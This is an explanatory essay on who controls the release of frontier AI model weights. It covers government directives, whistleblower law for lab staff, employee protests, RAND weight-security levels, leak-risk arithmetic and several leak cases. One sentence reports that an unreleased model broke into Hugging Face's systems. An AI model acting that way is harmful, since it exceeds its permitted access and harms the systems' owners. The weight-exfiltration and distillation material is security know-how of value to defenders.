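In 2026 the US government twice limited a release that a company had approved. Anthropic had first offered Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, only to selected partners. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

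Unlike an ordinary ban on sales, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use, which most frameworks leave to managers. The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models and had not published their weights.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that the company would first offer it only to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He called this arrangement the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

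This was formally a request, and OpenAI could perhaps have refused it. But Anthropic had just lost two models for its entire customer base, which gave the request considerable force. During the preview, OpenAI's sign-off was still necessary but no longer sufficient, because officials could veto any individual customer. This was a much finer control than OpenAI's own committee has described.

A government reviewer has some advantages over an internal one. Government officials don't depend on the company for their jobs or gain from its sales, and they may know about threats that the company doesn't. They can also apply the same limit to several companies at once, which removes the excuse that a rival will release a similar model anyway. But their interests also differ from the public's. A government might block a model to keep a capability for its own use, or approve one from a company it favours.

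In July, TechCrunch examined how little the government had disclosed about the way it evaluates and approves models such as OpenAI's Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Fable, according to CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026). A developer that wants to rely on federal clearance would need to know which tests the officials ran and who made the decision. Otherwise its own reviewers might fail to check for a danger because they wrongly believed the government had.

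## What staff may do when they oppose a release decision

Suppose two employees of the invented lab disagree with its chief executive. A safety tester wants to stop him from releasing a model that she thinks could help people attack hospitals. A researcher wants to publish the weights of another model, which the chief executive has decided to withhold, because she thinks it would help defenders. US law gives the tester some protection if she warns the right people. It gives the researcher much less, and none if she publishes the weights.

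### Disclosing secrets to report a crime or violation

The tester's evidence probably includes trade secrets, such as test results and details of how the model works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity, found in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, protects her from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses them in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects her if she includes them in a court filing under seal.

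Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. Employers must mention it in any contract that covers confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can't collect extra damages for wilful misconduct, or its legal fees, from the employee it failed to tell. Even a leaker could benefit. In the earlier example of a $200 million loss, the largest possible award would fall from $600 million to $200 million.

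The immunity is least useful when a release is dangerous but legal. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the tester could report such a violation. But if the lab fully complied with a weak framework, she may have no violation to report. The immunity also covers only trade secret law, so the lab might still sue her for breach of contract. It doesn't excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into a system to get the evidence.

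### California's protection for safety staff

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some employees who warn of a danger even if nobody has broken the law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it protects only a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester qualifies, but the researcher may not, and most of the lab's other staff would not.

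A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the state's AI transparency law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The tester's warning about hospitals might therefore fall outside the definition if human attackers would be directing the model.

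A covered employee can take her warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on the list. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors, except any she accuses. They need to share the reports only once a quarter, so a release can easily happen before the next one is due.

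If the lab dismisses an employee who made a report, she must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The Californian rule might not have helped her, because her concerns probably didn't involve a catastrophic risk.

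A protected report doesn't stop a release. The attorney general can seek a fine, but the law gives no one the power to block a model.

The researcher has less to report. Withholding a useful model isn't a catastrophic risk under this law, because the danger must come from the developer's own model. She could report that the lab stores the model carelessly or uses it dangerously inside the company. She could also report the lab for telling the public that it is withholding the model for safety when its executives only want to protect sales. That may be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the law forbids. An older California law protects employees who report violations even if they are not covered employees. A fine for a violation wouldn't make the lab publish the weights.

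### New York and the European Union

New York nearly went further than California. The RAISE Act, the AI safety law its governor signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, and banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

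New York's general whistleblower law still applies, and in some respects it protects staff better than California's AI law does. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it covers employees whatever their job. They can tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity they reasonably believe is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't have to show that 50 people could die. Employees must normally try to alert their employer before going to a public body.

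The New York law also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity. If the tester worked in New York and the chief executive ordered her to upload the weights, he couldn't lawfully punish her for refusing. California's older law protects a refusal only if the activity would be illegal.

People with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to anonymously submit reports, send documents and answer follow-up questions. The authorities should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, explains that this protection depends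 on having a contract governed by EU law, so an employee in California could use the tool and still lose her job.

The EU rules also protect an employee who goes public if she has reported a breach and the authorities haven't acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn about their company's models. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would do so. The bill went to a committee the same day and had gone no further by mid-June 2026, according to wtfvote.us's page on the bill. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as the proposal's best chance of a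 vote, but Congress had still not adopted it in August. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, which is a lower bar than California's standard of catastrophic risk. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors. Both versions would stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

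### Publishing weights in protest

The table shows how the main US laws now in force treat five things an employee might do. "Yes" applies only if the employee meets the law's other conditions.

| Action | Trade secret immunity | California's SB 53 | New York's general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation of law to the state attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns the attorney general of a lawful but dangerous release | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes |
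| Tells a journalist | No | No | No |
| Refuses to help with a dangerous release | Doesn't apply | No | Yes |
| Publishes the weights | No | No | No |

None of these laws would protect the researcher if she uploaded the weights in protest. She would be disclosing them to the public rather than confidentially to an official or an attorney, and reporting a violation doesn't require publishing a model. EU law wouldn't help her either, because it protects a disclosure only if the person reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal a breach. If the upload led to a death or injury, California would treat the leak as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state within 15 days.

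The law doesn't protect releasing a model, and it protects only some warnings about one. An employee who never touches the weights but tells a newspaper about a dangerous release has no protection under the three US laws in the table.

The trade secret immunity doesn't exclude any type of secret, so it might even cover handing over the weights in one narrow case. If the tester suspects that the lab has lied about what its model can do, an investigator might need to run the model to find out. The tester could then argue that giving the investigator a copy in confidence is a protected disclosure. Her argument would be much weaker if she had no permission to access the file. Handing over a copy would also be risky, because a state office may be worse at protecting the weights than the lab is. She would usually do better to tell the investigator what to ask the lab for.

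### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can discourage former staff from speaking even when whistleblower law would protect them. In 2024, OpenAI told a departing employee in an exit letter that she would lose the equity she had already earned unless she signed a release within 60 days. The release required her to keep its terms secret and barred her from making disparaging statements to any third party if they were reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. If OpenAI proved she had broken these promises, it could take back the equity and charge her its legal fees.

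Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed OpenAI's agreements with former staff in May 2024. Piper wrote that the agreements banned criticism of the company for life, and that even acknowledging them was a violation. The legal release did allow former staff to give information to state and federal agencies, so they could warn a regulator, but they could lose their savings if they criticised OpenAI in public.

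Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described Microsoft's unreviewed tests of GPT-4, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which included a non-disparagement clause. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, not the law, with making OpenAI back down. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

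In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. But they accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets, and they did not ask for a right to publish a model.

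### Petitions and resignations at Google

Staff who can't block a release can still try to make it damaging for the company. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A research scientist at Google DeepMind then tried to stop Google from accepting the department's terms. The dispute was over how a customer could use Google's models, but staff could use the same methods against a launch.

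The scientist reasoned that Google could do without a hundred research engineers but not without a few of its best-known people. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He avoided plans that relied on many senior people threatening to resign together, because Google could offer some of them large bonuses to stay and the others might then give up. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures on the brief had made some defence officials warier of relying on the company.

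The scientist also wrote a 25-page proposal for overseeing military contracts. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on each deal and could delay it by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but not in secret, because a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that they had. The proposal reached Google DeepMind's policy staff, but the scientist says they never gave an assessment of it.

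More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to reject classified contracts. In late April, news reports said that Google had agreed to let the department use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful government decisions. The scientist resigned, and he knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

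His account gives one side of the story. He assumes from the contract's weak terms that nobody with real influence threatened to leave, but he couldn't know everything executives said in private. Protest has also worked at Google before, in 2018, when the company dropped a military contract after employees objected. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. If the review was the real reason, a small group with a formal role achieved more than the hundreds who signed letters.

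OpenAI's staff had more success in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the company brought back Sam Altman, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But they overturned a decision the board was entitled to make, so staff pressure can weaken a formal check as well as make up for the lack of one.

Resignation also has a drawback for those who want a lab to be careful, because when a tester leaves, the lab loses someone who would have argued against the next release. A researcher who wants a model's weights published could resign and join a developer that publishes its weights, but she would have to leave the model behind.

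### Staff who think their strongest models are unsafe to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of leading AI companies thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

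OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Mills doesn't say how many employees hold these views, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. But if the report is right, many staff at both companies are in the tester's position. Giving every employee the right to publish would mainly empower the few who disagree with their worried colleagues.

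Some people in the debate would keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this would not remove the danger, and the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased. An employee who persuades her company not to release a model may therefore still have reason to oppose its use within the company.

### Whether any developer lets staff refuse

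No major AI developer is known to give individual employees a formal veto over releases, or a contractual right to refuse to work on one. Anthropic's 2025 rules required its Responsible Scaling Officer to take part in release decisions, but only that executive had this power. Any other employee who refuses to work on a release has to rely on state law, support from colleagues, or being hard to replace. Federal labour law protects staff who act together over their working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about danger to the public.

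A lab could promise not to punish anyone who refuses, on safety grounds, to help release a model. The effect of this promise would depend on how many other people could do the job. Suppose the chief executive wants to publish a dangerous model and asks each of the fourteen employees who can read the weights file to upload it. If each has an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is only 23%. If just two people could read the file, the chance would be 81%.

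## How many people can copy the weights, and how weights have leaked

Any of the fourteen employees who can read the hypothetical lab's weights file could publish it without permission. Invention assignments, publication reviews and board vetoes work only on people who ask permission or fear the consequences of acting without it. They don't prevent an employee from copying a file that her account can open. An intruder who takes over her account has the same access and isn't bound by her contract.

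### Limits on who can copy the file

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and published detailed advice on protecting weights. The advice describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic criminals but isn't designed to stop the lab's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Protection against disgruntled staff starts at Level 3.

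At Level 3, staff work with the weights only through systems that make copying difficult. A researcher can run or fine-tune a model through an approved interface without having a copy of the file. RAND would cap the number of people with more flexible access.

| Type of access | What it allows | Most people who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Output-limited | Running any code on the weights, but taking only a little data out | 100 |
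| Isolated network | Working freely with the weights on machines with no outside connection | 50 |
| Copying | Making another full copy, with separate approval each time | 20 |

A lab sometimes has to make a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Staff would have to renew their permissions periodically, and no outside service would have access to the weights.

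The experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab drastically cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Much of the software that researchers use to find faults in a model, or to study how it works internally, needs full access to the weights, so a strict limit makes work harder for some safety researchers. RAND thinks that better interfaces can remove much of this conflict, because researchers often need to work with the weights but rarely need to take copies away.

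The invented lab could easily follow this advice by moving its twelve researchers to an interface that lets them train and test models but not copy the weights. Only the two administrators could then copy them.

### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic said that it protected its model Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls, and that two people had to authorise any access to the weights. It also restricted which programs could run on staff computers, and had begun to limit how much data could leave the systems that held the weights.

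Limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being a large file. RAND suggests, as one option, letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. The 17.6-gigabyte version of VibeVoice would take about a year and a half, so the method protects large models much better than small ones. RAND warns that the limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it was ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

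Two-person approval for access to the weights is different from sign-off for a release. The second person checks whether a colleague needs the weights for her work, not whether the public should have them. A lab could have excellent access controls and still let its chief executive alone decide to publish any model.

Labs also log who uses the weights, and RAND recommends storing these logs in a form that nobody can edit. A log helps a lab identify a leaker and may deter one, but it stops a leak only if someone acts on it in time. In the xAI case, the company took 17 days to notice the copying it alleged.

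Anthropic's controls in 2025 were mainly designed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Its rules at the time covered basic insider risk, but not sophisticated insiders or employees under a government's control. The company said it was still improving its defences against sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, provides for risk reports on the company's models and external review of those reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* puts security first among the areas where the company needs to improve "quickly and dramatically", and sets a goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. That goal is weaker than a promise to cap the number of people with access to the weights, which outside reviewers could check.

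OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gives outsiders its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights and source code. Its newer rule against live internet access during training should also make the weights harder to send out.

Access controls on model files do less to protect research insights, which a later RAND report describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. They allege that he wanted to record confidential discussions of the company's technology.

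### A small risk shared by many people

For illustration, suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any one year, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For several years, *n* is multiplied by the number of years.

| People who can copy the weights | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance within five years |
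|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Everyone in the table is equally trustworthy. Most employers would be happy to hire someone with a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret for a year, but a lab that gives 1,000 such people a copy of the weights should expect a leak fairly soon. Nobody has measured the true figure for AI companies, and it probably varies a lot between people and between labs.

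Two-person approval lowers the risk without reducing the number of people with access. If the second person wrongly approves one improper request in ten, the yearly risk falls from 5% to 0.5% with 50 people, and from 63% to about 10% with 1,000. This works only if the approver examines each request, and someone who has to approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

Layoffs or a bitter dispute can affect everyone at once, so colleagues' risks of leaking the weights aren't really independent. Suppose the risk per person is zero in nine years out of ten and 1% in the tenth, which gives the same average of 0.1%. In the bad year, a lab with 50 people on its access list has about a 40% chance of a leak. A lab might therefore want to review that list when a conflict starts, although staff who lose access then could take it as an accusation.

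The formula matches the one for the unilateralist's curse, but it describes a different problem. The curse arises when well-meaning people misjudge a release, so sharing evidence can reduce it. A leaker may be angry, careless, bribed or deceived, and may never have asked whether the public would benefit. Showing him the safety tests might not deter him, and could even encourage him, because a more dangerous model is often worth more to a thief.

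The two risks also build up differently, because a lab usually makes only a few release decisions about a model but can lose the weights on any day it keeps them. Even a model that everybody agrees to shelve can leak until the lab deletes every copy.

A researcher might upload the weights because she thinks defenders need them. Her colleagues might persuade her that she has misjudged the danger. If they fail, the lab can still prevent the upload by making sure she can't copy the file.

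### NovelAI, October 2022

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. Its image model was a version of the openly released Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had trained further on anime-style pictures. Anlatan kept the weights of this version private. Subscribers could use the model on the company's servers but had no right to a copy.

In October 2022 NovelAI announced that someone had broken into its account on GitHub and other code repositories. Its software and model files were soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

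The company responded with copyright complaints. A user's post on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces several that Google received in November 2022. One was about a page on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, that someone was using to distribute leaked NovelAI model files.

A complaint like this can get a page taken down but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The post's title also accuses another image model, Anything v3.0, of infringing NovelAI's copyright. Anyone can retrain a leaked model or merge it with another, so a developer that wanted to recall its weights would also have to trace every model built from them.

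The NovelAI leak began with a break-in, so the number of trustworthy employees there made little difference. Later that month, the publisher of Stable Diffusion 1.5 put it online without another company's agreement. This wasn't a leak, because the publisher claimed the right to release it.

### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, it let outside researchers download the weights after approving them case by case. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Many institutions outside Meta therefore held lawful copies, each on its own computers and with its own security practices.

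On March 3, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. The files spread by torrent, a system in which people who download a file also help to distribute it. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the project. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got a copy from one.

Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the weights, but eventually gave up. A spokesperson said that the company aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them. In a letter from the US Senate (2023) that June, members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology asked chief executive Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They also asked how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model.

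Meta could not recall the copies, and it had less reason to pursue them after July 2023, when it openly released the weights of a successor, Llama 2.

The leak was more useful to people who ignored Meta's licence than to people who respected it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions but held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The article concludes that Meta should have made the model widely available from the start, since earlier open models had done much more good than harm. That argument is reasonable for a model of LLaMA's abilities, but for a model that could do serious damage, the same facts support not handing out the weights at all.

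The speed of the leak also suggests that 0.1% a year is too low for a group like this. If 1,000 people had held copies, each with that risk, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been about 2%. One case can't establish a rate, but either the risk per person was considerably higher, many more people had copies, or Meta was very unlucky.

### Mistral's Miqu, January 2024

The French developer Mistral gave a few selected customers early access to a model it had built from Llama 2, so that it could start working with them quickly. These customers held their copies lawfully. Mistral has not published its contracts with them, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it had distributed the model "quite openly". One copy leaked. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model or trace a particular copy.

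In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-1-70B on Hugging Face, and word of it spread through 4chan. VentureBeat reports that some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose, because the company often released models without warning. The Decoder reports that in most early tests by users, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model.

Mensch confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a *quantised* version, with the weights rounded to make the file smaller. He didn't publicly demand its removal, and suggested only that the person who had posted it might credit Mistral. Users debated whether Hugging Face should take the model down anyway in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the site, where one objected that Mistral "seems to not care".

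The files stayed online, and other people built new models from them. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, and a customer who knows this may guard its copy better. But it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because Miqu was, by Mensch's description, an old model, and the company regularly published weights itself. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to losing a model it had withheld as dangerous. RAND cites the LLaMA and Miqu cases when it writes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have irreversibly leaked.

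### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

No leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has become public. This is only weak evidence that weights have become safer, because someone who steals a model for a government or a competitor has good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state cyberattacks they knew of had never become public.

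The best-known recent incidents at Anthropic involved information about a model and access to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak in March 2026 revealed the company was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Competitors learned from the leak that the model, Claude Mythos, existed, but the leak did not give them access to it.

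Anthropic then gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. The companies could use the model but didn't receive its weights. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that what followed "was bound to happen."

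On the day Anthropic announced the programme, members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using the model without permission. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. Gizmodo reports that a member gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and screenshots as proof.

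Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still open and the full extent of the access was unclear.

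The group had only been using a hosted model, so Anthropic could end its access without finding and deleting any files. A host can also switch off a model for every customer, as Anthropic did in June with two later models. But a host has to know about a problem before it can respond. The group had used the model continuously since the launch and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story, so its members would have had time to attack someone if they had wanted to.

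People with hosted access can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports three US agencies' claim that six AI companies based in China distilled models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a large scale. Distillation takes time and many requests, which gives the host a chance to notice and block it, whereas someone who downloads the weights gets the whole model at once.

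### Sharing a model with selected partners

As far as anyone has reported, none of these four incidents began with a developer's employee deliberately publishing a model. NovelAI blamed an intruder. LLaMA probably leaked through someone Meta had approved, Miqu leaked through a customer's employee, and the Discord group used a contractor's account. Stricter rules on which employees may authorize a release would not have prevented any of them.

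A lab that gives weights to partners should include the partners' staff when it counts how many people can leak the model. Suppose 50 of the lab's own employees can copy the weights, and it gives copies to ten partners that each let 50 people do the same. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 5% to 42%. The lab probably didn't choose the partners' 500 people, and it may not know when one of them changes jobs.

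The risk of a leak matters for any plan to give defenders a model before everyone else. Commey's best plan, a head start of 1.72 years, assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. At the illustrative risk, the head start has a 92% chance of lasting that long if 50 people at the partner organisations can copy the weights, and an 18% chance if 1,000 people can.

Hosted access makes early sharing much less risky. A partner's careless employee can let a stranger use the model, as happened with Mythos Preview, but can't give that person a permanent copy. The lab should hold vendors to the same standard as partners, because a contractor who tests the model may have as much access as a customer.

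Some partners have good reasons to want the weights anyway. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to another company's servers, and Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself when hosted models refused its requests in July 2026. A lab could relax its hosted model's refusals for trusted defenders, or let a partner use the model on isolated machines that the lab controls. If neither is possible and the lab decides to hand over the weights, it should first review the model as it would for an open-weight release.

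## Models released by one party without the others' agreement

An organisation that helps build a model often has a copy of the weights before anyone has decided to release them. It can publish them under its own name and say it had the right to do so. Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for images and video, did this in October 2022 with version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

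### Who made Stable Diffusion

Researchers at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, among them Björn Ommer and Robin Rombach, developed the underlying method and published it in December 2021 in a paper written with Patrick Esser of Runway. Stability AI, a London start-up, then supplied the computing power to train a larger model. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes Ommer saying that Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it". Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that the company had always described itself as a collaborator.

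Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* (August 2022) credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project and said that training had taken a month on the company's own cluster. The university group published versions 1.1 to 1.4 later in August. Their licence named the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English judgment that reproduces many of the project's internal messages.

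Those messages show that people on the project had anticipated some of the trouble. In July 2022 Mostaque wrote that he didn't trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch", meaning that copies of unfinished versions might spread. In August an engineer at Hugging Face, which would host the weights, warned that the academic model and Stability's commercial service were about to share a name, which would make the two hard to separate if someone misused the open model.

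### The dispute over version 1.5

Runway published the weights for version 1.5 on Hugging Face after users had been expecting the release for weeks. The page's edit history shows that a Hugging Face staff member created the model's description on October 20 (Hugging Face, 2022).

Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face staff member julien-c wrote that Stability had called the release a leak of its intellectual property, and that Hugging Face didn't know what agreements, if any, the two companies had. Hugging Face marked the model's rights as disputed but left the files up while it waited for a formal legal request. It also invited both companies to explain themselves in public.

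Only Runway answered. Its chief executive said that version 1.5 continued research Runway had helped create and publish, that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and that an open licence covered it. He denied any breach and thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and julien-c closed the discussion.

Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, explained the delay in a blog post, writing that regulators and the public had pressed the company to do more to stop people from using the model illegally or to hurt others. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, had asked federal officials in September to act on Stable Diffusion. Jeffries added that Stability was forming a committee to write formal guidelines for releases, so it apparently had none when the dispute began.

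Most people in the discussion sided with Runway. One argued that the delay was pointless, because anyone could already download version 1.4 and switch off its filter for sexual images. He thought removing such images from the training data would only persuade people to stay with the older version. A few worried that Runway had given Congress a reason to restrict open models, and others objected that Runway had used the Stable Diffusion name for a release that Stability hadn't approved.

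### Why Runway's release stood

| | Ownership | Permission | Authority | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Claimed a part in the work through Esser | Cited the open licence | Could decide for Runway | Yes |
| Stability AI | Claimed the weights, then dropped its request | Had not agreed to the release | Could decide for Stability | Presumably, since its cluster trained the model |
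| Hugging Face | None | Allowed Runway to upload | Could remove the page | Yes, once Runway had uploaded it |

Nobody established who owned the weights. Copyright may not protect them, and if it does, a co-owner's right to release them could depend on the country. In the United States, a co-owner of a copyright can usually let other people use the work without asking the other owners, while in England all the owners have to agree. Rombach joined Stability that autumn as head of research, so each company then employed one of the two people the earlier licence named as owners.

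Several of Runway's defenders thought the licence settled the matter, because it gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute the earlier versions and anything derived from them, and version 1.5 was a continuation of version 1.2. One commenter concluded that nobody could steal such a model, and applied this to the weights taken from NovelAI that month. That argument goes too far, because the licence only permits people to share derivatives. It doesn't oblige the maker of a private derivative to publish it, or excuse a partner from a promise to keep it secret. The licence would have helped Runway only if Runway had made no such promise to Stability, and no contract between them has become public.

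No joint body had the authority to approve a release either. Each company could speak only for itself, and Runway had the file. Once Runway had uploaded the weights, only Hugging Face could still limit their spread. One commenter pointed out that hosts very often take disputed material down while they investigate a complaint, since an improper release usually does more harm than a needless delay. Doing so here would have put pressure on Runway to negotiate.

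The photo agency Getty Images later sued Stability in England over Stable Diffusion, and Stability denied having released versions 1.1 to 1.4 on the university group's pages. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that Stability had funded, assisted and publicised the project, but considered that the university group had published the models itself. Under the laws at issue, Stability would not have been directly liable for someone else's release even if it had commissioned it. Getty had dropped version 1.5 from its case, so the judge made no finding on it beyond calling it "unofficial".

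The judgment is about liability, so it doesn't settle who could have stopped Runway. But it shows how a partner's interests can change. Stability claimed version 1.5 as its property when it wanted to block the release, but when journalists asked about the model's misuse in 2024, the company emphasised that it had neither released nor maintained the model. Partners who build a model together would benefit from agreeing in writing, before training starts, on who may publish the weights and who will be responsible for the consequences.

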